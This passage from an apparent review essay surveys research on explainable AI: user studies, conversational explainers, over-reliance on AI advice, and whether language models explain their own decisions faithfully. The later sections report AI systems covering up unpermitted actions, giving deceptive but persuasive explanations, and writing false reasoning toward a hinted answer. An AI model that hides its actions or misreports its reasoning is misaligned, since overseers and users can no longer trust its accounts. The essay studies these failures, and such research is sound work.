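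The best argument for generation is that an explainer needs something true to convey. If the clerk wrongly believes that Alice's credit was the main reason, he can watch for every sign of confusion and adjust every sentence, and she will still come away with the wrong reason. Having something true to convey matters even more when a language model gives the explanation. Zhong argues that a language model which puts an explanation into words should use only claims that somebody has already recorded and supported. Any new reason it introduces needs evidence before it reaches the recipient. A written record also lets a colleague or a court examine exactly what Alice was told.

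None of this shows that Alice understands anything. Zhong treats that as a separate question, which only studies of recipients can answer.

### How often researchers ask people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count the studies across the field that had tested their methods on people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in the research database Scopus. Only 253 had a title or abstract that mentioned something like a "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested the method on people.

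The true share is probably much higher. The search looked only at titles and abstracts, so it missed papers that mention their experiments only in the main text. Its list of phrases omitted "user study", a very common name for such an experiment. The total also includes any paper that mentions explainable AI in its abstract, whether or not it proposes a method that needs testing. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested with people.

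Other counts support both the doubt and the reply. Nauta and colleagues, whom Suh and colleagues cite, examined 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five had evaluated with users. That is about 60 papers, nearly half of Suh and colleagues' total, from a tiny fraction of the literature. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) mentions another review of 73 studies with users. But four in five of Nauta and colleagues' papers had not evaluated with users, and a third offered only anecdotes. Wells and Bednarz surveyed 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, and found that 17 had no user testing. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* cites a review of 381 papers in which only 5% explicitly focused on evaluating methods in more depth.

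The tests that do exist vary in quality. Thirteen of Suh and colleagues' 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Some asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that contained obvious mistakes. Many tested students instead of the doctors or pilots the system was meant for. The papers that introduced SHAP and LIME both included experiments with people. In the LIME paper, non-experts who saw the explanations could pick which of two classifiers would work better in the real world.

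### Adding a layer that explains

Some researchers want to keep these methods and build on them. Sovrano and Vitali (2022), in *Explanatory artificial intelligence (YAI)*, argue that good explanations "start from, but are not, the output" of XAI. They imagine an applicant who learns that the bank rejected him for having too many "credit inquiries". The XAI method can't tell him how to reduce them, that only "hard" inquiries count, or what a hard inquiry is. The bank's documentation may answer all this but could run to hundreds of pages.

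Their program, YAI4Hu, searches such documents for the applicant. He can type a question or click on a term to get a short overview, then open more detail or move to a related term. Sovrano and Vitali compared it with three other tools, using a credit-approval system and a predictor of heart disease. One showed little more than the XAI output, one showed that output with all the documentation, and one gave overviews that answered only "how" and "why" questions. Participants took a quiz about each system while using one of the tools.

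People did best with YAI4Hu and worst with the bare XAI output and the full documentation. Poor results with the bare output were almost inevitable, because it contained the answers to only 5 of the 25 questions. The full documentation contained every answer, but people still did significantly worse with it than with YAI4Hu, which is good evidence against the assumption that information is enough.

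On questions that the bare output could answer, YAI4Hu's median score was higher for heart disease and the same for credit. The group that used the bare output had only 23 people, and the main comparison left out those who particularly enjoy or dislike hard thinking. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that YAI4Hu doesn't yet adapt to its user in any sophisticated way, so it is closer to a very good interactive display than to co-construction.

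In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious layer called "Explanatory AI". It would use language models to explain a recommendation in terms of the user's work, through conversation, pictures or video, and adapt to the user's knowledge and language. They contrast XAI's question, "How did the model arrive at this output?", with Explanatory AI's, "Why does this make sense?" A loan officer might need to answer the first question for the regulator and the second for the applicant.

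Meske and colleagues developed the idea partly from interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The nurses wanted help with wording and justifying their records, and explanations that sounded like advice from a colleague. None of them asked how an algorithm worked. This is useful evidence about nurses who use a system at work, but the system's decisions were not about them. Meske and colleagues illustrate their design principles with mock-ups, so we don't yet know whether a working system would help.

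They are careful about faithfulness, which they call fidelity. They think a layer may leave out detail, since that only makes an explanation less complete, but must never give a reason that the underlying model doesn't support, however sensible it sounds. One of their experts warned that a language model might embellish its answers to please the user.

Alice's case shows why they need this rule. The question "Why does this make sense?" assumes that the decision makes sense, and hers doesn't. A language model required to answer it could easily write a reasonable paragraph about the risks of lending to people with bad credit. That paragraph would agree with her Shapley values, so checking it against those scores alone would not catch the mistake. The layer would also need information about whether the bank had checked her credit.

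## Experiments on whether interaction improves understanding

In the imaginary bank example, Alice learnt more about her rejection from a clerk than she could have from a chart. To find out whether conversation also helps real people, researchers let one group ask questions, give another group a fixed explanation or a simpler tool, and test both afterwards. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers test and what the second group gets.

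### What the studies measure

A study of explanations can measure at least five things:

| Measure | What a participant does | Example about loans |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | Rates her own understanding | "I understand how the system decides" |
| Comprehension | Answers questions about facts and their connections | Why does a short credit history count against people? |
| Enabledness | Applies what she has learnt to a case | Which of these steps would get this person a loan? |
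| Prediction | Says what the system will do | Will the system approve this person? |
| Appropriate reliance | Makes decisions with advice that is sometimes wrong | Should the bank approve this person? |

Felt understanding is the easiest to measure, but Chromik and colleagues' loan study showed that it can rise while people still predict badly. Prediction tests are also imperfect, because people can get some of the answers right by common sense alone. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested how well people predicted a model's output before and after they saw explanations. It treats prediction as a form of enabledness, so the rows of the table overlap.

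It also matters whether people still have help when they take the test. In *SimXAI* (2026), participants looked up answers by talking to an explaining program, and the researchers counted how many turns each correct answer took. This measures how well the program supplies answers, but someone could do well and remember none of them.

Reliance needs the most careful measurement. Suppose a loan officer makes a first decision on each application, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. She and the AI disagree at first on eight applications, and the AI is right about five of them. Two shares then describe how well she relies on it:

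- **Taking correct advice:** of the five cases where the AI was right, she switches in four, or 80%.
- **Keeping a correct answer:** of the three cases where she was right, she stands firm in one, or 33%.

An officer who always followed the AI's advice would score 100% when the advice was right and 0% when it was wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and researchers can't distinguish it from good judgement if they record only how often people agree with the AI.

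### Asking a chatbot to monitor and scaffold

In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model explains better when its instructions ask for co-construction. They gave Llama 3.1 70B one of two prompts. The basic prompt told it to act as an explainer. The other also told it to monitor the user's understanding and scaffold its explanations, defined monitoring and scaffolding, and asked it not to mention that it was doing either.

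Participants chatted with the model for up to 15 minutes about the board game Quarto, the formation of black holes or the human sleep cycle. Their goal was to learn enough to explain the topic to someone else. The researchers kept data from 277 of the 300 people who finished.

| | Basic prompt | Monitoring and scaffolding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding before (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Felt understanding after (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
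| Comprehension (14 questions) | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Enabledness (5 questions) | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| How co-constructive the model seemed (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Only the last row shows a significant difference between the prompts. With the second prompt, the model more often asked what people already knew. People also sent more messages (9.3 on average, compared with 8.2) and offered more information of their own, but they did no better on the tests.

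The averages may hide differences between people. With the second prompt, fewer participants got about 10 of the 14 comprehension questions right, and more did better or worse than that. Fichtel and colleagues take this as a sign that co-construction helped some participants. If so, it seems to have hindered others, since the averages were nearly equal. But the difference in spread was small, with a standard deviation of 16.6 percentage points for the second prompt and 15.6 for the basic one. For enabledness, the standard deviation was larger with the basic prompt.

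Participants who more often explained things in their own words during the chat tended to score higher on comprehension. This fits the research on self-explanation, but the link was weak (a rank correlation of 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement). People who had understood more may also have been more willing to explain. Scores rose about as much with how often the model explained things (0.17), so the correlations don't show that asking people to explain works better than explaining things to them.

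Scaffolding seems to have been the weaker half of the model's performance. In 14 conversations with the second prompt, a participant signalled that they hadn't understood something. Fichtel and colleagues used the Gunning fog index, which estimates how hard a text is to read, to compare the model's explanations before and after this signal. The text became about 15% easier for sleep and 14% easier for black holes, but 38% harder for Quarto, and the results varied widely between conversations. Readability is only a rough sign of scaffolding, because a good example can make a text longer and more complicated.

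Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and current models may follow such instructions better. The topics are a more lasting limitation, because a language model can learn about sleep and black holes from its training data but would need information about a bank's system to explain why that system rejected Alice. The researchers also tested comprehension only after the chat, so we can't tell how much anyone learnt from either version.

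Evidence from students who use AI tutors is similarly discouraging. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that, after controlling for students' earlier results and the kinds of request they made, the level of scaffolding in a tutor's replies accounted for an extra 1 to 2% of the variation in scores on three exams, which wasn't significant for any of them. The tutor's style was correlated with what students did next. They most often asked a conceptual question after an explanation and supplied more context after a prompt to think. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) likewise found that people contributed more constructively in conversations with scaffolding, across six kinds of task. These are correlations, but together with Fichtel and colleagues' results they suggest that getting people to participate is easier than improving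 their understanding.

### An explainer that keeps track of its listener

Llama had to work out from the chat what each person had understood, and nothing in the system recorded its conclusions. SNAPE, a program that Amelie Robrecht and Stefan Kopp developed at Bielefeld University, has an explicit partner model. Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp (2025), in *SNAPE-PM*, describe an extended version that explains Quarto. It works in a loop:

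1. It stores the game as a network of small facts, such as that your opponent chooses your piece, and estimates how well the listener understands each one. Positive feedback raises the estimate and negative feedback lowers it.
2. It estimates the listener's expertise, mental load, attentiveness and willingness to speak up.
3. It chooses the move that promises the greatest gain in understanding. It can introduce a fact, answer a question, or return to an earlier fact with a paraphrase, an example, a further detail or a comparison with another game.
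4. It takes in the listener's response, updates its estimates and plans again.

The program uses Bayes' rule to make the estimates in the second step. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to a listener being an experienced player or a novice, and assumes that experienced players respond positively to 60% of remarks and novices to 40%. Each positive response then multiplies the odds that the listener is experienced by 1.5. After three in a row, the odds are about 3.4 to 1, or a 77% chance, and the program would start to favour comparisons with chess over simple examples.

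Robrecht and colleagues based this link on an earlier study, in which people who considered themselves more expert gave more positive feedback. Negative feedback showed no such link. Under this method, a polite novice who approves of everything will therefore look like an expert.

*Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) reports an experiment with 199 people, divided about equally among three versions of the program. The simplest version stated each fact once and accepted no feedback. The second let people click a positive or negative smiley or type a question, but it tracked only their understanding of each fact. The third used the whole partner model. Everyone then took a 32-item test, which included game situations where they had to choose what to do.

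People who used the full version scored significantly higher than those who used the simplest one. Users of the second version scored in between and didn't differ significantly from either group. People felt they understood about equally well with all three versions, and were about equally satisfied. They found the simplest version more consistent than the other two, and better structured than the full one. This may be partly because the adaptive program sometimes put off answering a question until it had explained something else.

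The researchers conclude that the broader partner model made the difference. But understanding did not differ significantly between the second and third versions, which is the comparison that would test this. The adaptive versions also averaged about 147 turns, compared with 80 for the simplest, and included examples and paraphrases that the simplest version left out. Some of the gain may have come from this extra material, regardless of whether it was tailored to the person. The researchers could test this by giving a fourth group the same number of turns, with the extra examples chosen at random.

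An earlier user study of SNAPE seems to have had a similar result. Mindlin and colleagues cite it as evidence that interactive explanations can improve tested understanding but also take more time and reduce satisfaction.

### Simulated listeners

Before the test with 199 people, Robrecht and colleagues ran their program with five simulated listeners, some of which changed their feedback habits partway through. The program developed a distinct strategy for each. Simulations are an easy way to check that the program responds to feedback as intended, but because simulated listeners don't have to play Quarto, they can't show that the strategies work.

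Kalo and colleagues (2025), in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, tested a chatbot that explains how another program learnt to define a category, such as Oscar-winning actors, from examples. The chatbot draws on records of where the data came from and how the program processed them. Language models played six characters, including a "curious citizen" and a "data skeptic", who each questioned the chatbot for up to three turns. Another language model rated the conversations from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. The characters' average ratings ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 for correctness but only from 3.2 to 4.0 for engagement.

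The seven criteria did not include whether the listener had understood. Kalo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers doubt whether such ratings can replace human ones, and they propose checking them against how well explanations work in practice. They rightly argue that testing every kind of user on every kind of system would be impossible with real people. However, a simulation is most useful for finding problems somebody has already thought of, and real users can be confused in ways nobody expected.

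### Questioning an AI about its decisions

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, found several such surprises when they asked 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore to judge image classifiers. Participants saw five pictures that three classifiers had labelled identically, along with the parts of each picture that had influenced each classifier's label. From this they had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures. For example, a classifier whose label was based on a cat's head and body was a better choice than one whose label was based on the background.

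Half of the participants then discussed an explanation of another picture in a text chat. They thought they were talking to an AI system, but experts in machine learning wrote the replies. The other half read about the explanation for 15 minutes, the average length of the chats. Both groups then answered the original questions again. Some participants saw explanations from LIME, the local surrogate method, and others saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM.

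| | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% |

At first, people who saw LIME's explanations scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, so they had learnt almost nothing from them. Conversation raised their scores by 15 percentage points, while reading hardly helped. In this study, how well people felt they understood rose along with their scores, by more than a point on a seven-point scale after the conversations.

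The chats show why reading had so little effect. Several people thought a heatmap showed the temperature of the animals, and one asked, "So a heat sensor is not required?" Others thought LIME was the classifier. The experts often hadn't anticipated such questions, so a guide they wrote would probably not have answered them.

This is good evidence that conversation can help people understand an explanation, but the helpers were human experts, and a program might do worse. Zhang and colleagues also chose pictures for which the best classifier had the most sensible explanations, so people could do well by trusting whatever looked sensible. The study didn't test whether their greater trust was deserved.

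Mindlin and colleagues used a program instead, though a much simpler one. Participants tried to predict whether a model would classify people as earning more than $50,000 a year. One group read a report containing all the explanations. The other group could get the same kinds of explanation by clicking on questions such as which attributes mattered most, or what would happen if one changed. The answers appeared in a chat window.

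The group that clicked on questions predicted the model's behaviour significantly better in the final test, although the two groups had scored about the same beforehand. The test statistic implies that a random member of this group would outscore a random member of the other about 65% of the time. The groups didn't differ in self-rated understanding or confidence, so ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

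The people who improved most usually asked which attributes were important and then explored them one at a time. Those who improved least asked fewer questions. Both groups rated the answers about changing a single attribute as the least useful, although the people who improved most used them much more.

Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. To detect inattention, they had added a meaningless attribute called "Work Life Balance" and excluded people who cited it as a reason for their final predictions. Some of these people may have paid attention but misunderstood the model, in which case the rule removed people the explanations had failed to help. The rule applied to both groups, but we can't tell whether it affected them equally.

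### When explanations make people follow bad advice

Better understanding should help people notice when an AI is wrong. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 people who decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants made a first decision, saw the AI's advice, and decided again. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group got no explanations, and the others could explore five types of explanation in one of four ways:

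- a dashboard with a tab for each type
- a chat in which people chose questions from a menu
- the same chat with extra messages that compared the AI's reasons with the user's own
- a chat in which people could type anything and GPT-4 replied, using the same explanation methods

| | Final decisions correct | Took the AI's correct advice | Kept own correct answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
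| No explanations | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Menu chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Menu chat with comparisons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct answer. With GPT-4, people kept only 11% of the correct answers that the AI disputed, significantly fewer than with the dashboard. The menu chat also made people more likely to accept good advice than having no explanations did. These effects largely cancelled out, and the groups didn't differ significantly in decision accuracy. The GPT-4 group did about as well as the group without explanations but took nearly three times as long.

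According to the paper's abstract, people understood the AI better through conversation than through the dashboard. The statistical tests don't support this. He and colleagues found no significant difference in felt understanding between the dashboard and the two menu chats, and the GPT-4 group did worse than those three groups on the objective measure of understanding. That measure is doubtful too. It compared the three factors that people named as important to their own decision with the factors that mattered most to the AI, so a loan officer who understood the AI's reasons perfectly but disagreed with them would get a low score.

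The reliance figures are more convincing, though each participant saw only about three wrong recommendations, and the researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up that wasn't in their pre-registered plan. They suspect that fluent conversation made the AI's advice more persuasive and gave people an illusion of understanding. In keeping with this, people who felt they understood more, or trusted the AI more, tended to over-rely on it.

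Over-reliance may be avoidable if people know in advance that the AI makes mistakes. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) told 42 people that a model for predicting bike rentals was imperfect. They had deliberately trained it on too little data, so it made implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. Everyone saw charts showing how each factor affected the predictions. During a practice phase, one group could question an assistant based on an OpenAI language model, while the other could consult a fixed list of questions and answers. Participants then made new predictions without this help.

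On average, people's predictions were off by 99 rentals and the model's by 121, so people had not simply copied the model. They answered about 48% of questions about the model correctly, where guessing would give 20%, and identified 33% of its weak spots, compared with 17% by guessing. None of these results differed between the groups. But Kruschel and colleagues present the study as a trial run for a larger one, and with 42 people it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants also made only modest use of either kind of help.

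### Correcting a misreading

Giving someone another explanation may not help if they have already misread the first. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scores requests for a higher credit card limit. When people wanted to know something that an explanation didn't cover, they often made up an answer without noticing. For example, a person may see that a factor lowered the score and conclude that increasing that factor would help, although the explanation doesn't show what a change would do. Neither a dashboard with further explanations nor an ordinary conversational explainer reliably corrected such mistakes.

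The researchers then built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why, then provides an explanation that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation doesn't support, both for feature attributions and for curves that show how a prediction changes with one factor.

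The providers of Günther and colleagues' explanation cards have to anticipate misreadings, whereas Xuan and colleagues' chatbot can respond to a question that reveals one. The chatbot's monitoring is narrower than what Fichtel and colleagues asked Llama to do, and it may have worked better because the chatbot had something definite to look for.

### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison probably explains much of the disagreement. Interaction improved tested understanding in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Mindlin and colleagues, and in the test of SNAPE's full version. In all three, the comparison group received fixed material and couldn't ask for anything. The studies that found no benefit compared conversation with something people could also use selectively. Fichtel and colleagues' basic chatbot also answered questions, He and colleagues' dashboard let people choose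 what to look at, and Kruschel and colleagues based their list of answers partly on questions people had asked in earlier tests. This pattern suggests that choosing what to find out helps people more than the finer adjustments researchers have added so far. However, the six studies differ in many other ways, and a direct test would have to vary the choice and the adjustments separately.

The tasks also require different things. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a dashboard works only if a clinician can tell which view answers her question. Conversation should help when people struggle to find the right information, as did those who thought a heatmap measured temperature. In He and colleagues' study, people had to decide whether the AI was wrong about an applicant, and even a perfect account of its reasoning wouldn't settle that without some knowledge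 of lending.

Motivation affects whether people use the help. In Fichtel and colleagues' study, people who were more interested in the topic beforehand found the model slightly more co-constructive, and the most successful participants in Mindlin and colleagues' study asked more questions. In most of these experiments, the participants were online workers paid to learn about something that didn't affect their lives. A rejected applicant has a stronger reason to ask questions, so the experiments may underestimate how much she would benefit from interaction, but she may also be more willing to believe an answer that gives her hope.

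Finally, most of the programs could respond only to clicks and typed text. Fichtel and colleagues think the lack of gestures and other unconscious signals made monitoring harder. This is plausible, although Clark and Krych's Lego pairs did no better when they could see each other's faces.

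## When an AI system explains itself

In most of the examples so far, the explainer was separate from the system it explained. A clerk explained the bank's software, for instance, and GPT-4 explained another model's advice about loans. A large language model can both make decisions and explain them. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring software with a language model that decides on each application and then answers the applicant's questions. A rejected applicant can ask it whatever she likes, and it can fit its answers to what she already knows. But it generates those answers in the same way as any other text, so they may not match whatever led it to reject her.

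### Agentic interpretability

Researchers at Google DeepMind want to make the most of this ability to converse. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should act like a teacher who measures success by what the student understands. What they call agentic interpretability has three parts:

- The model helps proactively. As well as answering questions, it clears up points the user didn't ask about and suggests what to look at next.
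- The user's understanding grows over many turns, with room to go back and clarify.
- The model and the user each form a mental model of the other. The model keeps a partner model of what the user knows and has misunderstood, and the user gets a better idea of how the model works.

They contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers open a model up and examine it.

Most XAI research treats explanations as a means to an end such as debugging. Kim and colleagues also value understanding for its own sake, because they worry that people will fall behind as models improve. They imagine, for example, a model trained on the whole history of a software project, including its failures and the developers' discussions. A researcher could talk to it about her next experiment, and it could point out a pattern she had overlooked. Their examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no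 experiment.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation can miss important behaviour that neither side brings up. They think inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better, because researchers who use them to trace a model's internal mechanisms aim for an account complete enough to detect deception reliably.

Agentic interpretability also needs a cooperative model. In 2025, Kim and colleagues thought most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, which gave people time to catch up. That time may be running out, since *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), an account of work at Anthropic, reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

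Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could question a possibly deceptive model while switching parts of it off, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. They could then compare the model's account with what they observe. Kim and colleagues also hope that long, probing conversations would lead such a model to contradict itself. This assumes that keeping up a deception is as demanding for a model as for a person, and they give no evidence that it is.

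Kim and colleagues concede that "models do not know why they behave as they do". A model may handle long texts badly, for example, without being able to report it. They recommend "co-discovery", in which the user proposes test cases and both sides learn from the results. The model's own explanation is then only a hypothesis, and most of the evidence comes from the test cases.

### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

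There is some evidence from chess that people can learn a machine's own concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any human. AlphaZero can't describe its ideas, so the researchers, who included Kim, had to find them inside it:

1. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a pattern that was stronger throughout the preferred line. In symbols, they wanted a list of weights v, most of them zero, for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the numbers in the preferred line and z⁻ for those in a rejected one. (They reversed the inequality for things AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding.)
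2. They found positions that exemplified each pattern and used them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept a pattern only if this helped the weaker version choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the patterns.
3. They discarded another 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for those patterns about as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

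Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each first tried a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
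| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, provoking Black into advancing a pawn near its king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and two of four after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

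Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had four participants and no comparison group, so we can't rule out that the second set of puzzles was easier. The grandmasters may also have learnt to look for strange moves in general, although Schut and colleagues think players this good already do that.

The study tested people on what AlphaZero would play, which is much better evidence of understanding than asking whether they felt they understood. But it didn't test explanation through conversation, because the grandmasters learnt from examples and never received a description of any concept. This had an advantage, since AlphaZero couldn't mislead them with a plausible story about its reasons. Schut and colleagues suggest that future students could try out their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds.

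### When a conversation goes well but the account is false

A language model can tell such a story. The main objection to relying on its explanations runs as follows:

1. Someone understands why a system did something only if her account of it is at least roughly true.
2. A conversation can succeed socially even though the system's account is false. The answers can be fluent, relevant and fitted to what she knows, and she can go away satisfied.
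3. So the success of the conversation isn't evidence that she understands.

The first premise is reasonable as long as "roughly" leaves room for simplification, since every useful explanation leaves things out. The second is hard to deny. But the conclusion is a little too strong. Burnt toast can set off a smoke alarm, but the alarm is still evidence of a fire because it goes off more often when there is one. Similarly, a good conversation is evidence of understanding unless people receive false accounts about as well as true ones.

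*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people saw language models' responses one at a time. They rated responses with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment with 1,192 people in which deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than both honest explanations and deceptive verdicts without an explanation. This makes sense, because a system that doesn't have to be accurate can choose whichever explanation sounds best. However, the explanations were about misinformation, not the system's own behaviour.

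Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people spot a model's mistakes. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam for engineering students, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Participants had learnt enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve most of the problems. They earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25, and each saw something different with the answer:

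| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

(The last column follows from the accuracy figures in the paper.)

In a study by Palod and colleagues, written reasoning and one-sided arguments both made people much more likely to accept right answers and only slightly more likely to accept wrong ones. These results only partly support the study's conclusion that both are persuasive but not informative. People who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, as did people who saw arguments for and against. People who saw only the answer judged 53.8% correctly. The groups were small, so some of these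 differences may be due to chance.

Still, even the best groups did only about ten percentage points better than guessing. The experiment tested whether people could recognise a right answer, not whether the explanation described how the model had reached it. The arguments, at least, could not have been reports of DeepSeek R1's own reasoning, because a different model wrote them.

An AI system may be able to persuade people without an accurate model of them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people and o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, try to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that changed its choice only if it learnt facts relevant to its assigned values. o3 did very well when it could see what the program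 knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well when they had to ask.

With human listeners, however, o3 was more persuasive than people were, significantly so when it could see what the listener knew and valued. Moore and colleagues suggest that it succeeded partly through rhetoric. Newer models may be better at finding out what someone knows, but the result shows that persuading someone and tracking what they understand are separate abilities. Kim and colleagues' proposal depends on the model tracking what the user understands, and a user can easily mistake persuasiveness for that ability.

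A satisfying conversation with a model is therefore weak evidence at best that its explanation of its own behaviour is true. How much this matters depends on how often such explanations are false.

### How well models describe themselves

Claude gave a false account of its reasoning when Anthropic researchers set it a difficult maths problem with a wrong hint. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude wrote out convincing steps that led to the hinted answer, but when the researchers traced its internal activity, they found that it had not done the calculation. Those steps would have misled a student who asked how Claude had solved the problem.

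Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something broader, which was whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases:

1. A model makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it.
2. The researchers choose another case from the same data that differs in no more than two respects, such as the patient's age.
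3. A second model predicts what the first will decide in the new case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model decides the new case, and the researchers check both predictions.

Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has added 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carried information about their behaviour. Scores fall short partly because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, which makes perfect prediction impossible. But Qwen3-32B scored 36%, when its inconsistency would have allowed 78%.

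Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five observer models made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It drove on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Its first explanation had given no reason to suspect that gender mattered. The explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas like this one, with an average score of 6%, and most useful for predicting diabetes, with 43%.

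Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had made the same decision. The observers' predictions were then slightly less accurate, which suggests that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the replacement explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so the observers could have learnt most of the same things from any capable model that agreed with the decision. This weakens the case for asking the system itself, although the remaining tenth may include reasons that another model would not guess.

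All the observers were language models, so the study can't show how much people would learn. It also covers situations where the models had no obvious motive to hide anything.

It isn't clear whether larger models will solve the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in two families of models with public weights, but no clear trend among closed models.

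### Testing the explanation by predicting behaviour

Kim and colleagues answer the main objection by testing what people have learnt. After the conversation, users try to predict what the model will do in new cases. The researchers accept the objection's conclusion that a good conversation isn't evidence, and look for better evidence in these predictions.

The bank could try this with volunteers, who would discuss a rejection with the model and then predict its decisions on ten other applications. The bank should run those applications in separate sessions. Asking the model what it would decide would only produce another statement of the kind the volunteers were trying to check, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that asking a model to explain a decision can influence the decision itself.

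An account of how a system works can yield good predictions and still be false. For example, the image classifier described earlier labels an animal "spider" because of the web behind it. Someone who thinks it counts legs will predict every label correctly as long as all the spiders in the test are on webs. The mistake will show only if somebody thinks to include a spider on a bare wall. Mayne and colleagues add that their measure describes average behaviour, which may not be enough in safety-critical settings, where one rare failure could be serious.

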